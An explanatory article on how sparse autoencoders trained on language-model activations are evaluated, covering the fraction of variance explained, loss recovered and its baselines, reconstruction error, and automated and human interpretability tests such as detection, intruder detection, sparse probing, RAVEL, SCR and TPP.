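# Fraction of variance explained and interpretability as criteria for evaluating sparse autoencoders

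## What a sparse autoencoder does and why there is no direct test of its success

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that researchers train on the internal states of a larger one, usually a language model. It approximates each state as a sum of a few directions from a long learned list. Researchers hope that each direction stands for one concept a person can understand, such as text in Arabic script, so that the few directions in use at any moment describe what the model is representing. They judge SAEs by how accurately the sum reproduces the original state, usually measured as the fraction of variance explained (FVE), or by how understandable, correct and useful the directions are. A better score on one criterion can come with a worse score on the other.

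### Activations, neurons and superposition

A language model receives text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. At each layer, it represents every token as a vector of numbers called an activation. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues, 2023) mainly studies two small models, whose activations have 512 and 1,024 entries.

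In some layers, each entry of an activation is the output of one neuron. Reading these entries one at a time works badly because many neurons are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several unrelated things. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) cites a neuron in the vision model Inception v1 that responds to cat faces and the fronts of cars, and reports finding one in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. There is even less reason to read entries one at a time in the residual stream, the running total to which each layer adds its output, because no operation in the network singles out the individual axes.

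The usual explanation is superposition, the hypothesis that a network represents more concepts than it has dimensions. A space of n dimensions has room for only n perpendicular directions, but the number of *nearly* perpendicular directions it can hold grows exponentially with n. A network could therefore give every concept its own direction by letting the directions overlap a little. The overlap causes interference, which means that when one concept is present, those with overlapping directions look faintly present too. Interference does little harm if each concept is rare, because overlapping concepts then seldom occur together and a nonlinear step can filter out the small false signals.

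*Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume et al., 2022) showed this in tiny networks that had only two dimensions in which to store five artificial concepts of unequal importance. When the concepts were always present, the network stored the two most important at right angles and dropped the other three. When each concept was absent from 80% of inputs, it stored four of them as two opposed pairs. At 90%, it stored all five as the points of a pentagon.

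It is less certain whether large language models do the same. In their survey *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) still class superposition in large language models as a hypothesis, and they point out that polysemantic neurons are weak evidence for it because such neurons can have other causes. In an example from Bricken's team, a model has a single on-off neuron and must predict the next token in four mutually exclusive situations, each with its own correct answer. If the neuron fires in only one situation, the prediction loss is ¾ ln 3, about 0.8. If it fires in two, the loss falls to ln 2, about 0.7. Training therefore favours the neuron that fires in two situations, even though there is no superposition. Models are also known to represent some concepts by something other than a single direction, and an SAE has no simple way to express these because it deals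 only in directions.

Here, a feature is a concept or direction that the studied model itself represents, whether or not anyone has found it. The literature often uses the same word for the directions an SAE learns, which obscures the question of whether those directions match the model's own. Even the narrower sense is hard to define. Elhage and colleagues tried several definitions and tentatively settled on properties of the input to which a sufficiently large network would reliably devote a neuron. They decided against defining features as properties humans can understand, because a network may well represent things that people do not yet understand. Barez and colleagues likewise allow for concepts with no natural human description. An SAE could therefore learn exactly the features a model represents and still contain directions that nobody can put into words.

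### From activation to sparse code and back

The method assumes, as Cunningham et al. state explicitly, that each activation is a weighted sum of unknown feature directions and that most of the weights are zero. The task is to learn a set of directions that includes a close match for every true feature. This problem is called sparse dictionary learning, and neuroscientists and signal-processing researchers studied it for decades before anyone applied it to language models. Sparsity makes the problem solvable. When there are more directions than dimensions, infinitely many weighted combinations add up to the same activation, and only the requirement that few weights be non-zero narrows them down.

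An SAE handles an activation $x$ in the following steps. The encoder multiplies $x$ by a matrix and adds a constant vector, which yields one number for every direction in the list. An activation function (a simple nonlinear rule, unrelated to "activation" as used above) then sets most of these numbers to zero. In the basic design the rule is ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero:

$$z = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}\,x + b_{\text{enc}})$$

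The result $z$ is the sparse code. The decoder turns it back into an approximate activation by adding up the directions $d_i$, each in proportion to its entry in the code:

$$\hat{x} = b_{\text{dec}} + \sum_i z_i\, d_i$$

A latent is one entry of the code together with its decoder direction. It is active, or fires, when its entry is above zero. The decoder directions together form the dictionary, and their number is the SAE's width. L0 is the average number of latents active per token, so a lower L0 means a sparser code. Bricken and colleagues trained SAEs with widths from 512 to 131,072 on a layer of 512 neurons, using 8 billion activations. Within a year, Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, trained one with 16 million latents on GPT-4.

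Training adjusts encoder and decoder together to make a loss as small as possible:

$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert_2^2 + \lambda \sum_i z_i$$

The left-hand term is the squared error of the reconstruction. The other is a sparsity penalty, called the L1 penalty, weighted by the coefficient λ. Ideally the penalty would count the active latents, but a count changes in jumps and provides no useful gradient for training, so the penalty sums their values instead. Training could then lower the penalty by halving every value and doubling the length of every direction, without changing the reconstruction or which latents are active. Researchers prevent this by fixing the length of each direction at one.

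The L1 penalty also causes shrinkage. If a latent's direction is already correct and its proper strength on some token is $a$, the loss $(a - z)^2 + \lambda z$ is smallest at $z = a - \lambda/2$, so the SAE always underestimates the strength. This makes the reconstruction worse without making the code any sparser. Much of the SAE design work in 2024 aimed to avoid this.

The main designs differ in how they enforce sparsity. ReLU SAEs use the L1 penalty described above. *Improving Sparse Decomposition of Language Model Activations with Gated Sparse Autoencoders* (Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues, 2024) introduced the Gated SAE, in which one part of the encoder selects which latents fire and another estimates how strongly. The penalty applies only to the selecting part. TopK SAEs, which Gao and colleagues adapted from earlier work, drop the penalty and keep the k largest entries for each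 token. BatchTopK SAEs, from *BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders* (Bussmann, Leask and Nanda, 2024), keep the n × k largest entries across a batch of n tokens, so k is only the average number kept per token. JumpReLU SAEs, from *Jumping Ahead* (Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues, 2024), give each latent its own learned threshold, set anything below it to zero, and penalise L0 directly.

With TopK and BatchTopK the researcher chooses L0 directly, whereas reaching a target L0 with a JumpReLU SAE takes trial and error with λ. TopK uses the same number of latents on every token, even when there is little to describe. Bussmann's team removed that restriction with BatchTopK, and their SAE used a single latent on some tokens and more than 80 on others. Under BatchTopK, a token's code depends on the other tokens in its batch, so after training the team replaced the selection rule with one fixed threshold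 for all latents. *Persistent Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) uses BatchTopK for every SAE in the study.

### Training without an answer key

The loss has no term for concepts, meaning or the studied model's features. It could not have one, because nobody has a list of a language model's true features. In *SAEBench*, Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025) give this as the reason researchers train SAEs on proxies, namely sparsity and reconstruction.

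A single latent can sometimes be tested almost directly. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken et al., 2023) describes a latent that appears to stand for Arabic script. Arabic script occupies known ranges of character codes, so the researchers could score text for it independently of the SAE. It makes up 0.13% of the training tokens but 81% of the tokens on which the latent fires, and 98% of those on which it fires strongly. Deleting the latent's contribution made the model worse at predicting Arabic characters. This is good evidence about one latent, but the paper acknowledges that such cases were picked because they are easy to check, and that a comparable test for, say, text about fantasy games would be hard to write. Successful checks also can't show which features the dictionary has missed, because that would require a list of the model's features, which we don't have.

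The same team looked for a single number to evaluate SAEs, as test loss does for ordinary machine learning models, and reported finding nothing satisfactory. They had hoped to measure the total information in the SAE and the data together, because they reasoned that the best description is the shortest. But an SAE with hundreds of latents active per token and a low reconstruction error could score better than a sparser one, and the measure did not generally track how interpretable the latents seemed. They instead relied on reading latents by hand, counting how many fired and how often, checking reconstruction error, and experimenting on toy models whose features they had built in.

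Sparsity and reconstruction are reasonable but limited stand-ins. Neither is worth much alone, because any activation is easy to reproduce with enough active latents, and an SAE whose latents never fire is perfectly sparse. Combining them makes sense because, if activations are sparse sums of features, a dictionary of the true features reconstructs them well with few latents. Cunningham and colleagues cite experiments and theory in which training with an L1 penalty recovers the directions that generated the data. But researchers need the converse, that an SAE with good sparse reconstruction has found the true features. This is a stronger claim, and they can't check it directly for a real language model because they don't know what the true features are.

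### The sparsity-fidelity curve becomes the standard comparison

The early papers did not rely heavily on reconstruction to evaluate SAEs. In September 2023, Cunningham's team argued for SAEs mainly by scoring how well a language model could describe their latents, compared with neurons and with directions found by older statistical methods. They also noticed that a heavier sparsity penalty lowered reconstruction accuracy. A month later, Bricken's team used the mixture of checks described above.

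In 2024 researchers moved from asking whether SAEs work to asking which SAE works best, so they needed a way to rank them. Reading latents by hand is slow and partly a matter of opinion, while L0 and fidelity (a general term for reconstruction quality) are quick to compute. The Gated SAE paper uses two main measures of quality, L0 and loss recovered, which is the share of the model's prediction quality that survives when reconstructions replace its activations. The paper compares designs by training SAEs of each at different values of λ and plotting fidelity against L0. Each design traces a curve, and the design with the higher curve is judged better. The paper also gives the older design 50% more latents to equalise training compute, because a wider SAE tends to reconstruct better whatever its design.

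The TopK and JumpReLU papers followed within months and justified their new designs in much the same way. *Jumping Ahead* explains that, for a given training method and width, making the code sparser usually reduces fidelity, so progress means improving fidelity at every level of sparsity. In December, Bussmann's team made the case for BatchTopK on reconstruction and sparsity alone. They did not directly assess whether people could interpret the latents, but supposed that these would be about as interpretable as those of TopK because the designs are so similar. Karvonen and colleagues later wrote that the trade-off between sparsity and fidelity had dominated SAE development, with interpretability results often secondary or inconclusive.

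The people who built these designs knew the measure had limits. The Gated SAE paper warned that an SAE can score well and still be useless for interpretability, and for that reason it included a small blinded study with human raters. Gao and colleagues wrote that a better curve is not the end goal and proposed several other metrics. But the curve made SAEs from different papers comparable, and ranking them by it relies on two assumptions.

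One assumption is that, at equal L0, better reconstruction means a better SAE. Gao's team describe an extreme case in which this fails. An SAE of unlimited width that may use only one latent per token can assign a latent to every possible activation. It then reconstructs everything perfectly at the lowest possible L0, but reveals nothing about how the model organises its concepts. Real SAEs have finite width, so the example shows that the assumption has a limit, but not whether SAEs of ordinary size come near it.

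The other assumption is that any reasonable L0 is as valid as any other. On this view, lowering L0 makes the description shorter but less faithful, and the remaining latents still correspond to true features. In practice, "reasonable" has meant roughly 20 to 200 active latents per token. Earlier work found the most interpretable latents in this range, and Karvonen and colleagues advise testing any new design across it. The curve gives no reason to prefer one end of the range to the other.

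## What the fraction of variance explained measures and what it misses

The fidelity axis of a sparsity-fidelity curve usually shows either the fraction of variance explained or a measure of how well the model still predicts text. FVE compares the SAE's squared error with that of a trivial guess, the average activation:

$$\mathrm{FVE} = 1 - \frac{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert x-\hat{x}\rVert^2}{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert x-\mathbb{E}[x]\rVert^2}$$

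Here $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over tokens, and $\lVert\cdot\rVert^2$ is the sum of a vector's squared entries. The denominator is the total variance of the activations. A perfect reconstruction scores 1, an SAE that outputs the average activation for every token scores 0, and anything worse scores below 0. Some papers instead report the fraction of variance unexplained (FVU), which is one minus this score.

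Suppose activations have only two entries and a text has four tokens, with activations (13, 6), (13, 4), (−7, 6) and (−7, 4). Their average is (3, 5), and the squared distance of each from the average is 10² + 1² = 101. An SAE reproduces the first entry exactly but always gives 5 for the second. Its squared error is 1 on every token, so its FVE is 1 − 1/101, or 99.0%, even though it has lost all the information in the second entry. This loss lowers the FVE so little because the second entry accounts for only about a hundredth of the variance.

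### Different calculations under one name

*Feature Starvation as Geometric Instability in Sparse Autoencoders*, by Chaudhry, Yano and Monod (2026), and *Persistent Sparse Autoencoders* both compute FVE with the variance of the error in the numerator instead of its mean square. The two numerators differ by the square of the average error, so a constant offset does not lower FVE in the variance version. If the SAE in the example gave 8 for the second entry instead of 5, its mean squared error would rise from 1 to 10 and FVE as defined above would fall to 90.1%, while the variance version would stay at 99.0%. The gap should be small on text like the training data, because training can remove a constant offset by adjusting the decoder's constant vector. It could widen on other kinds of text.

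Gao and colleagues first subtract from each activation the mean of its own entries and scale the result to length one. They then divide the SAE's mean squared error on these rescaled vectors by the error of always predicting the average vector, and report the result as a normalised mean squared error. This would equal FVU if it were computed on the original activations. Chaudhry and colleagues also scale every activation to the same length.

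Rescaling activations to the same length changes how much each token counts. Suppose two tokens have activations with squared lengths of 10,000 and 100, and an SAE's squared errors on them are 100 and 50. Ignoring the mean for simplicity, the pooled error is 150 out of 10,100, so 98.5% is explained. If the activations are rescaled to the same length and the relative errors stay at 1% and 50%, the average error is 25.5%, so only 74.5% is explained. The pooled score depends mostly on the token with the larger activation, while the rescaled score weights both equally. Both are valid, and "FVE" in a paper may refer to either.

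### A few large activations can dominate the score

In real models, the imbalance between tokens can be far greater than in this example. Many models produce massive activations, which are extremely large values in a few entries of the activation vectors for a few tokens, often the first token of a text. These values can be nearly the same whatever the text is about. Because variance grows with the square of the distance from the mean, a few such tokens can account for most of it.

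Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, measured this in ten language models. In the middle layers, between 70% and 99.9% of the variance lay along a single direction, the first principal component, which is the direction in which activations vary most. If $w_1$ is its share of the variance, the unexplained fraction splits into two parts:

$$\mathrm{FVU} = w_1\,\mathrm{FVU}_{\text{main}} + (1-w_1)\,\mathrm{FVU}_{\text{rest}}$$

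Their SAEs reconstructed the main direction almost perfectly, so the first term was close to zero. The unexplained fraction in the other directions should therefore have been about $1/(1-w_1)$ times the reported FVU, and this prediction matched their measurements to within 0.2%. On Qwen-2.5-7B, their SAEs explained 99.96% of the total variance but left 33.0% of the variance outside the main direction unexplained, roughly 890 times the reported FVU.

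This makes FVE hard to compare between models or between layers of one model. The table gives the FVE of a hypothetical SAE at values of $w_1$ that Delisle and Tan measured. This SAE reconstructs the main direction exactly and always leaves 20% of the remaining variance unexplained.

| Model and layer | Variance along the main direction | Resulting FVE |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B, middle | 99.9% | 99.98% |
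| GPT-2, middle | 97.0% | 99.4% |
| Pythia-1.4B, middle | about 94% | 98.8% |
| Gemma-2-9B, middle | 70.0% | 94.0% |
| Pythia-1.4B, final | 11% | 82.2% |

The FVE also depends on which tokens are included and whether the activations are rescaled, so two papers can report very different FVEs for the same dictionary without either making a mistake. In Llama-3.1-8B, leaving out the first position of each text cuts the main direction's share from 97% to 3%, whereas in Qwen-2.5-7B it stays at 99.7%. For Qwen Scope, a public collection of SAEs, the FVU outside the main direction was 92 to 220 times the total FVU in the layers tested. The two figures nearly agreed after Delisle and Tan removed the 0.8% of activations with the most extreme lengths. For one of the GPT-2 SAEs that OpenAI released, the ratio of FVU outside the main direction to total FVU was 10.9 on the original activations and 1.03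 on the normalised ones that the SAE was built to reconstruct.

Ranking SAEs by FVE can also put them in the wrong order for someone interested in the content of ordinary tokens. Whitening rescales activations before training so that all directions vary about equally. On Qwen-2.5-7B, it reduced the error outside the main direction by 39.4% but multiplied the total error by 2.4, so the whitened SAE had a lower FVE.

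The model does use the main direction to steer attention, and when the researchers trained SAEs without it, they added it back before passing the reconstruction to the model, so errors along it deserve some weight. But this component can determine nearly all of the score, even though a single number per token describes it completely. The researchers' own SAEs were fairly small and trained on only 5 million tokens, so the 33% may not carry over to better-trained ones. The dilution follows from the formula and doesn't depend on how good an SAE is, but its size varies across published SAEs. The median ratio was 2.1 for Google's Gemma Scope 2 collection, but only 1.02 to 1.05 for the original Gemma Scope, Llama Scope and OpenAI's GPT-2 SAEs.

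### Rare features, interchangeable latents and unlimited dictionaries

Even without massive activations, a feature's effect on FVE depends on how often it occurs and how strong it is. Suppose a feature is present on 1 token in 10,000 with magnitude 5, in a model whose activations have an average squared length of about 784. It adds 25 to the squared length on those tokens, or 25/10,000 = 0.0025 on average, which is about 0.0003% of 784. This estimate neglects the mean and any correlation with other features, so only its order of magnitude matters. Losing a thousand such features could lower an SAE's FVE by about 0.3 percentage points, as much as losing one equally strong feature that is present on every tenth token.

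FVE therefore gives almost no information about whether an SAE has found a rare but important concept, such as one that appears only when the model discusses a particular kind of weapon. Training has the same bias toward frequent concepts, because the loss also averages squared error over tokens. In one synthetic-data experiment in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), SAEs explained 71% of the variance, but the features they recovered were almost all among the most frequent.

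FVE also depends only on the finished sum $\hat{x}$, and different sets of latents can produce the same sum. Delisle and Tan showed this on GPT-2 by training several TopK SAEs that differed only in their random starting point. They ranked each SAE's latents by how much deleting them harmed the model's predictions, then checked whether the top 50 had close matches in the other SAEs. Only 6.4% did. This was largely due to the main direction, which a TopK SAE can build with the same reconstruction error from either one aligned latent or many partly aligned latents whose other components cancel out. Adding an L1 penalty, which penalizes the many-latent solutions more heavily, raised the share with matches to 94.9%. L0 moved only from 64.00 to 63.47, and the unexplained variance outside the main direction from 13.94% to 13.87%, so the two kinds of SAE would be at nearly the same point on a sparsity-fidelity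 curve. A latent that disappears when the random seed changes is a poor candidate for a true feature, though a match between runs does not prove that a latent is one.

The limiting case is the SAE of unlimited width from the previous section, which is in effect a lookup table. It has an FVE of 100% at an L0 of 1, so no other SAE could beat it on the curve. Karvonen and colleagues cite the same case and regard the curve as necessary but not sufficient for evaluating SAEs.

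The same effect occurs in a milder form at ordinary widths. A code conveys information partly through which latents are active, and a wider SAE has more possible combinations. Each doubling of the width adds roughly one bit per active latent, so at an L0 of 64, going from 16,384 latents to 131,072 adds about 190 bits to the description of every token. The wider SAE can use these bits to reconstruct more accurately even if its latents don't correspond any better to features. Gao and colleagues consider it unfair to compare reconstruction error across widths because a wider SAE has a looser bottleneck. Extra active latents also make reconstruction easier, so FVE is most informative when both width and L0 are fixed.

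### Loss recovered and the choice of baseline

An error in the reconstruction may or may not matter to the model, and FVE doesn't distinguish between the two. As He, Wang and colleagues (2026) put it in *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders*, it reflects reconstruction only at the level of activations. To measure the effect on the model, researchers run it with the SAE's reconstruction in place of the original activation and record its cross-entropy loss, the standard measure of how badly it predicts the next token. Loss recovered places the result on a scale between the intact model and a damaged one:

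$$\text{loss recovered} = \frac{H_0 - H_{\text{SAE}}}{H_0 - H_{\text{orig}}}$$

$H_{\text{orig}}$ is the loss of the intact model, $H_{\text{SAE}}$ is the loss with the reconstruction in place, and $H_0$ is the loss with every entry of the activation set to zero. A score of 100% means the reconstruction does not increase the average loss, and 0% means it is no better than setting the activation to zero.

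The deletion baseline inflates the score. In the residual stream, setting an activation to zero removes everything the earlier layers have computed for that token and ruins the model's predictions, so almost any reconstruction scores well by comparison. Suppose the loss is 2 for the intact model, 2.3 with the SAE, and 12 with the activations deleted. Loss recovered is then 9.7/10, or 97%. If the baseline were a milder intervention with a loss of 5, the same SAE would score 2.7/3, or 90%.

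Chaudhry and colleagues use such a milder baseline, replacing each activation with the average over the batch. They argue that zeros push activations outside the network's normal range, which exaggerates the damage. The average activation already contains whatever is common to most tokens, so the score measures only what the SAE adds to that. Other researchers use no baseline and report the plain increase in loss. This raw number is hard to interpret, as Gao and colleagues note, because an increase of 0.3 could be trivial or disastrous.

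"Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders" (2024) proposed translating the damage into the training compute needed for a language model that predicts text as well as the original does with the SAE in place. The paper tested an SAE with 16 million latents on GPT-4, replacing the activations at a single layer with the SAE's reconstruction. Measured against deleting those activations, the SAE recovered 98.2% of the loss, but GPT-4 then predicted text only about as well as a model trained with 10% of its pretraining compute. The two figures differ so much because a language model's loss falls slowly as training compute grows, so a small increase in loss is equivalent to a large reduction in compute.

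The compute figure is a better guide to how much of the model an SAE leaves out, but calculating it requires loss figures for comparable models trained with less compute, which outside researchers often lack. It is also an average over tokens, so it doesn't show which abilities have got worse. A rare feature that matters a great deal on a few tokens has little effect on any of these loss measures, and the lookup-table SAE would get a perfect score on all of them.

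FVE is a reasonable substitute for the loss when comparing SAEs of one design at one L0 and one place in the network, but it is unreliable for other comparisons. Gao and colleagues found a clean relationship between reconstruction error and the increase in loss when they held L0 fixed and varied only the width. The relationship broke down in some cases when they changed the number of active latents after training. It also differed between designs, with TopK SAEs harming predictions less than others at the same reconstruction error. He and colleagues trained SAEs on Alibaba's Qwen3 models and compared L0 values of 80 and 160. Averaged over layers, FVE hardly changed, but the model generally predicted text better with the larger L0. Their SAEs reached a substantial FVE on the outputs of attention layers, as they did elsewhere, but replacing those outputs with the SAEs' reconstructions tended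 to hurt predictions more.

### What the reconstruction error consists of

Some of the variance may remain unexplained however large the SAE is. When Gao and colleagues fitted curves to the error of increasingly large SAEs, the fit improved substantially if they allowed for some error that remains at any size. They suggested that activations may contain structure other than the features an SAE can learn or, in the extreme case, unstructured noise.

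In *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2025) tested how well a linear map could predict an SAE's error $x - \hat{x}$ from the original activation $x$. They collected about 247,000 activations from each model, using only tokens after position 200 because earlier tokens are easier to reconstruct. They fitted the map on some tokens and tested it on others. It explained between 15% and 72% of the variance of the error, depending on the SAE, and about half in a typical case. A linear map could not predict random noise, so SAEs must be systematically missing some parts of the activation space.

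The researchers considered whether the map was only undoing shrinkage, since reconstructions from the Gemma Scope SAEs they used are still about 10% too short. If shrinkage explained the result, the predicted error would point in the same direction as the activation, with a cosine similarity near 1, but the similarity was only around 0.5. A linear function of the activation predicted the size of the error even better than its direction, accounting for 70% to 95% of the variance in size. Larger SAEs also tended to have high error on the same tokens as smaller ones.

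The nonlinear error is what remains after adding the linear prediction to the reconstruction. In the middle layers studied, it stayed roughly constant as width grew from 16,000 latents to a million at a fixed L0, so the improvement came almost entirely from reducing the linear part of the error. In other layers, the nonlinear error fell slightly with width. For layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B at an L0 of about 60, the fitted curves imply that even an infinitely wide SAE would leave 18.6% of the variance unexplained, including 12.2 percentage points of nonlinear error. These figures assume that the trend continues far beyond the width of any SAE trained so far.

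Engels and colleagues trained a new SAE on each part to test whether the two differ in kind. The SAE trained on nonlinear error left 59% of its variance unexplained, compared with 54% for the other, and its latents scored about 5 percentage points lower for interpretability. These differences are modest, but they fit the idea that the nonlinear part contains fewer undiscovered features. Adding either part back to the reconstruction improved predictions roughly in proportion to that part's size, so the model uses some of the nonlinear part, which wider SAEs of the same kind may never capture. Gao and colleagues warn that an SAE with any reconstruction error may miss the features most relevant to behaviour.

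One possible cause is the encoder, which has to choose the active latents in a single step and may choose badly. Engels and colleagues tested this with inference-time optimisation. They kept the dictionary fixed and replaced the encoder with gradient pursuit, a search procedure that builds up a code step by step to reduce the remaining error, using the same number of latents as the original code. This lowered the total unexplained variance by 3% to 5%, so FVE rose, but the fitted level of nonlinear error only fell from 12.2% to 11.7%. The researchers hypothesise that the search corrects easy linear errors such as shrinkage. Choosing latents better evidently can't supply what the dictionary lacks at that level of sparsity. And since the search didn't change the dictionary's directions, the gain in FVE is no evidence that they match the model's features any better.

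## How the quality of latents is measured and how reliable the measures are

FVE and loss recovered depend only on the reconstruction. Researchers judge the latents themselves by whether they are "interpretable", a word used for three different properties. A latent can be describable, meaning that people can tell what makes it fire. It can match a concept that researchers have already labelled, such as French text. It can also allow control, meaning that changing it changes one behaviour of the model without affecting the others.

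A latent can have one of these three properties without the others. A latent that fires only on the word "the" is easy to describe but of little use to someone studying how a model represents professions. One that fires on all French texts and no others matches a concept, but deleting it may change nothing if other latents also encode that the text is French. SAEBench, the suite built by Karvonen and colleagues, includes measures of all three.

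### Describing a latent in words

The automated interpretability score measures how well a written description of a latent predicts where it fires. In early versions, a language model used the description to predict how strongly the latent would fire on each token, which took a large model and a lot of compute. Two tests that need less compute are now common. In detection, the model predicts whether the latent fires anywhere in a passage. In fuzzing, it predicts whether the latent fires on the marked tokens in a passage.

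SAEBench uses a form of detection. It samples 1,000 latents, excluding any that never fire. For each one, GPT-4o mini is given passages that activate the latent, with the active tokens marked, and writes a description. In a separate query, a language model is given this description and 14 unmarked passages in random order. Two are the passages that activate the latent most strongly, two come from a sample weighted by activation strength, and ten are random. The model predicts which passages activate the latent, and the score measures the accuracy of these predictions.

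A Gemma Scope SAE scores about 0.84 on this test. The baseline is about 0.7, because a judge that rejects every passage is right on 10 out of 14 (71%) if none of the ten random passages happens to activate the latent.

The score also mixes the quality of the latent with the quality of its description. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations*, point out that the prompt and the method of generating descriptions can affect the result, and that a latent may have a clear meaning that doesn't fit into a sentence. The test also hardly checks whether a latent fires everywhere it should. If a latent for Japanese cities misses Osaka, the score drops only when one of the ten random passages mentions Osaka, which will almost never happen.

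The score also doesn't depend on how much of the model's activity the described latents cover. A latent that fires once in a million tokens counts as much as one that fires in every sentence, and activity that the SAE fails to reconstruct doesn't affect the score. An SAE could therefore leave half the variance unexplained and still get a perfect score. A stricter test would replace the latents' real activations with activations predicted from their descriptions, then check whether the language model still works. Paulo and Belrose tried this in separate work and describe the results as mostly negative.

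A high score can also result from the test's design. Chen (2026), in *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, examined fuzzing results for GPT-2 latents on Neuronpedia, a public website for browsing latents. Each activating passage is a 17-token window centred on the strongest activation, so the peak is always the ninth token. In the other passages, a random sampler places the marks. A rule that answers "yes" whenever the ninth token is marked is right on almost every item without using the description, and it scored higher than the language models that took the test. SAEBench's test passages have no marks, so this rule can't be used there, but Chen warns that cropping and selecting examples can reveal answers in other ways too.

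### Recognising a latent without a description

Paulo and Belrose of EleutherAI measure interpretability without using descriptions of the latents. They count a latent as interpretable if a person can intuitively grasp what it responds to and so tell activating passages from others. Their main test, intruder detection, presents five passages of 32 tokens, and the task is to find the one that doesn't activate the latent. They mark the active tokens in the other four passages and about as many random tokens in the intruder. All four activating passages come from the same tenth of the latent's range of activation strengths, so the test can cover weak activations as well as strong ones. Random guessing would find the intruder 20% of the time.

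They took the test themselves on 56 latents from TopK SAEs trained on SmolLM2 135M, a very small language model. They found the intruder 65% of the time, and 78% of the time for the strongest activations. They scored above 80% on a third of the latents and below 30% on one in seven. Claude 3.5 Sonnet took the same test, and its scores for individual latents correlated with the human scores at 0.84. Its scores were mostly lower than the human ones, which suggests that it wasn't relying on patterns too convoluted for people to see.

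Scores based on descriptions agreed less well with the human results. For the same latents, the correlation was 0.69 for fuzzing and 0.50 for detection, the kind of test SAEBench uses. A correlation of 0.50 means that one score accounts for a quarter of the variation in the other, and with 56 latents the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from 0.27 to 0.67. Some of the gap may arise because the humans were also looking for intruders, which is a different task from fuzzing or detection. Paulo and Belrose also tried a test that takes much less compute, using a small embedding model to measure whether activating passages resemble each other more than they resemble the rest. Its correlation with the human scores was 0.48, and they suspect that its results depend on the passage as a whole and very little on the token on which the latent fires.

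In a variant of the intruder test, all five passages activated the latent, but one did so at a different strength. If each latent stood for a single concept that is either present or absent, activation strength would be unrelated to the text and accuracy would stay near chance, which is 20%. Llama 3.1 70B found the odd one out 51% of the time when four passages came from the strongest tenth of activations and one from the weakest tenth. For many latents, weak activations occur in noticeably different text from strong ones, so a description written from the strongest examples may cover only part of what the latent responds to.

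Agreement between measures seems to be worse for image models. *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) adapted the automated interpretability score to SAEs trained on vision models, and a user study confirmed that the adapted score reflected how people judged the quality of explanations. But the standard interpretability metrics for these SAEs did not correlate with that score or with one another.

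### Matching latents to labelled concepts

Sparse probing starts from a concept and looks for latents that track it. In SAEBench, Karvonen and colleagues use 35 yes-or-no tasks from five datasets, such as whether a text is in French or whether a biography belongs to a nurse. SAEBench runs each text through the SAE and averages each latent's value over the tokens. It picks the k latents whose averages differ most between texts with and without the concept, trains a simple classifier on those k averages, and tests it on new texts. An accuracy of 90% at k = 1 would mean that a threshold on one latent's average sorts 90% of the new texts correctly. On a middle layer of Gemma 2 2B, a classifier that uses raw entries of the activation instead of latents gets about 65%.

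A newer version called sae-probes has 113 tasks and tunes its classifiers more carefully. At k = 1 it still tests at most 113 latents, or 0.17% of an SAE with 65,000. Karvonen and colleagues acknowledge that all their measures based on labelled concepts share this limit. People also thought of the concepts in advance, so an SAE gets no credit for finding a feature nobody expected.

Because the classifier sets its own threshold, a latent can score well even if it also fires weakly on many texts where the concept is absent. The test also averages over a whole text, so it doesn't measure whether the latent fires on the right tokens. A good result shows that the concept can be read from the latent, but not that the model uses the latent's direction.

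### Changing one thing at a time

RAVEL tests for control directly by editing the model's internal state and checking its answers. For example, the aim might be to change the model's answer about which country Paris is in to Japan, while keeping French as its answer about the language spoken there. SAEBench encodes the activations for "Paris" and "Tokyo" with the SAE, copies the values of certain latents from Tokyo to Paris, decodes the result, and puts it back into the model. It chooses which latents to copy by training a mask, a yes-or-no choice for each latent, on 7,000 examples. The cause score measures how often the model gives the new country, and the isolation score measures how often it still gives the old language. The disentanglement score is the average of the two.

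Copying no latents should leave every answer unchanged and copying all of them should change every answer, so either would score about 0.5 if the SAE's reconstruction didn't itself affect the answers. A supervised method that learned its own directions scored 0.87, which is a rough guide to what is achievable. RAVEL covers only a few attributes of cities and Nobel laureates. It also doesn't show that the chosen latents represent the whole concept because, as Karvonen and colleagues note, changing a few important latents can be enough to change an answer.

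Spurious correlation removal (SCR) sets a stricter condition by deleting latents, which removes a concept only if the deleted latents include all those that carry it. In one of its tasks, a classifier learns to tell professors from nurses using biographies in which all the professors are men and all the nurses are women, so it picks up on gender as well as profession. SAEBench then sets to zero the latents most closely linked to gender and tests the classifier on a balanced set of biographies:

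$$\mathrm{SCR} = \frac{A_{\text{deleted}} - A_{\text{biased}}}{A_{\text{ideal}} - A_{\text{biased}}}$$

$A_{\text{biased}}$ is the classifier's accuracy before the deletion, $A_{\text{deleted}}$ is its accuracy afterwards, and $A_{\text{ideal}}$ is the accuracy of a classifier trained on profession alone. If these are 60%, 74% and 95%, the score is 14/35, or 0.4. An SAE scores well if a few of its latents contain the information about gender but little information about profession.

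Targeted probe perturbation (TPP) extends the idea to several classes, such as dentists, attorneys and architects. Each class has its own classifier. SAEBench deletes the latents most important for class $i$ and records $D_{ij}$, the drop in accuracy of the classifier for class $j$:

$$\mathrm{TPP} = \operatorname{mean}_{i=j} D_{ij} - \operatorname{mean}_{i \neq j} D_{ij}$$

If deleting a class's latents typically lowers the accuracy of its own classifier by 20 percentage points and that of the other classifiers by 2, the TPP score is 0.18. Both SCR and TPP depend on how many latents are deleted, and SAEBench reports results for up to 500. Each metric uses only two datasets. Neither involves running the rest of the language model, so they measure effects on separate classifiers and not on the model's behaviour.

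### What damaged SAEs score

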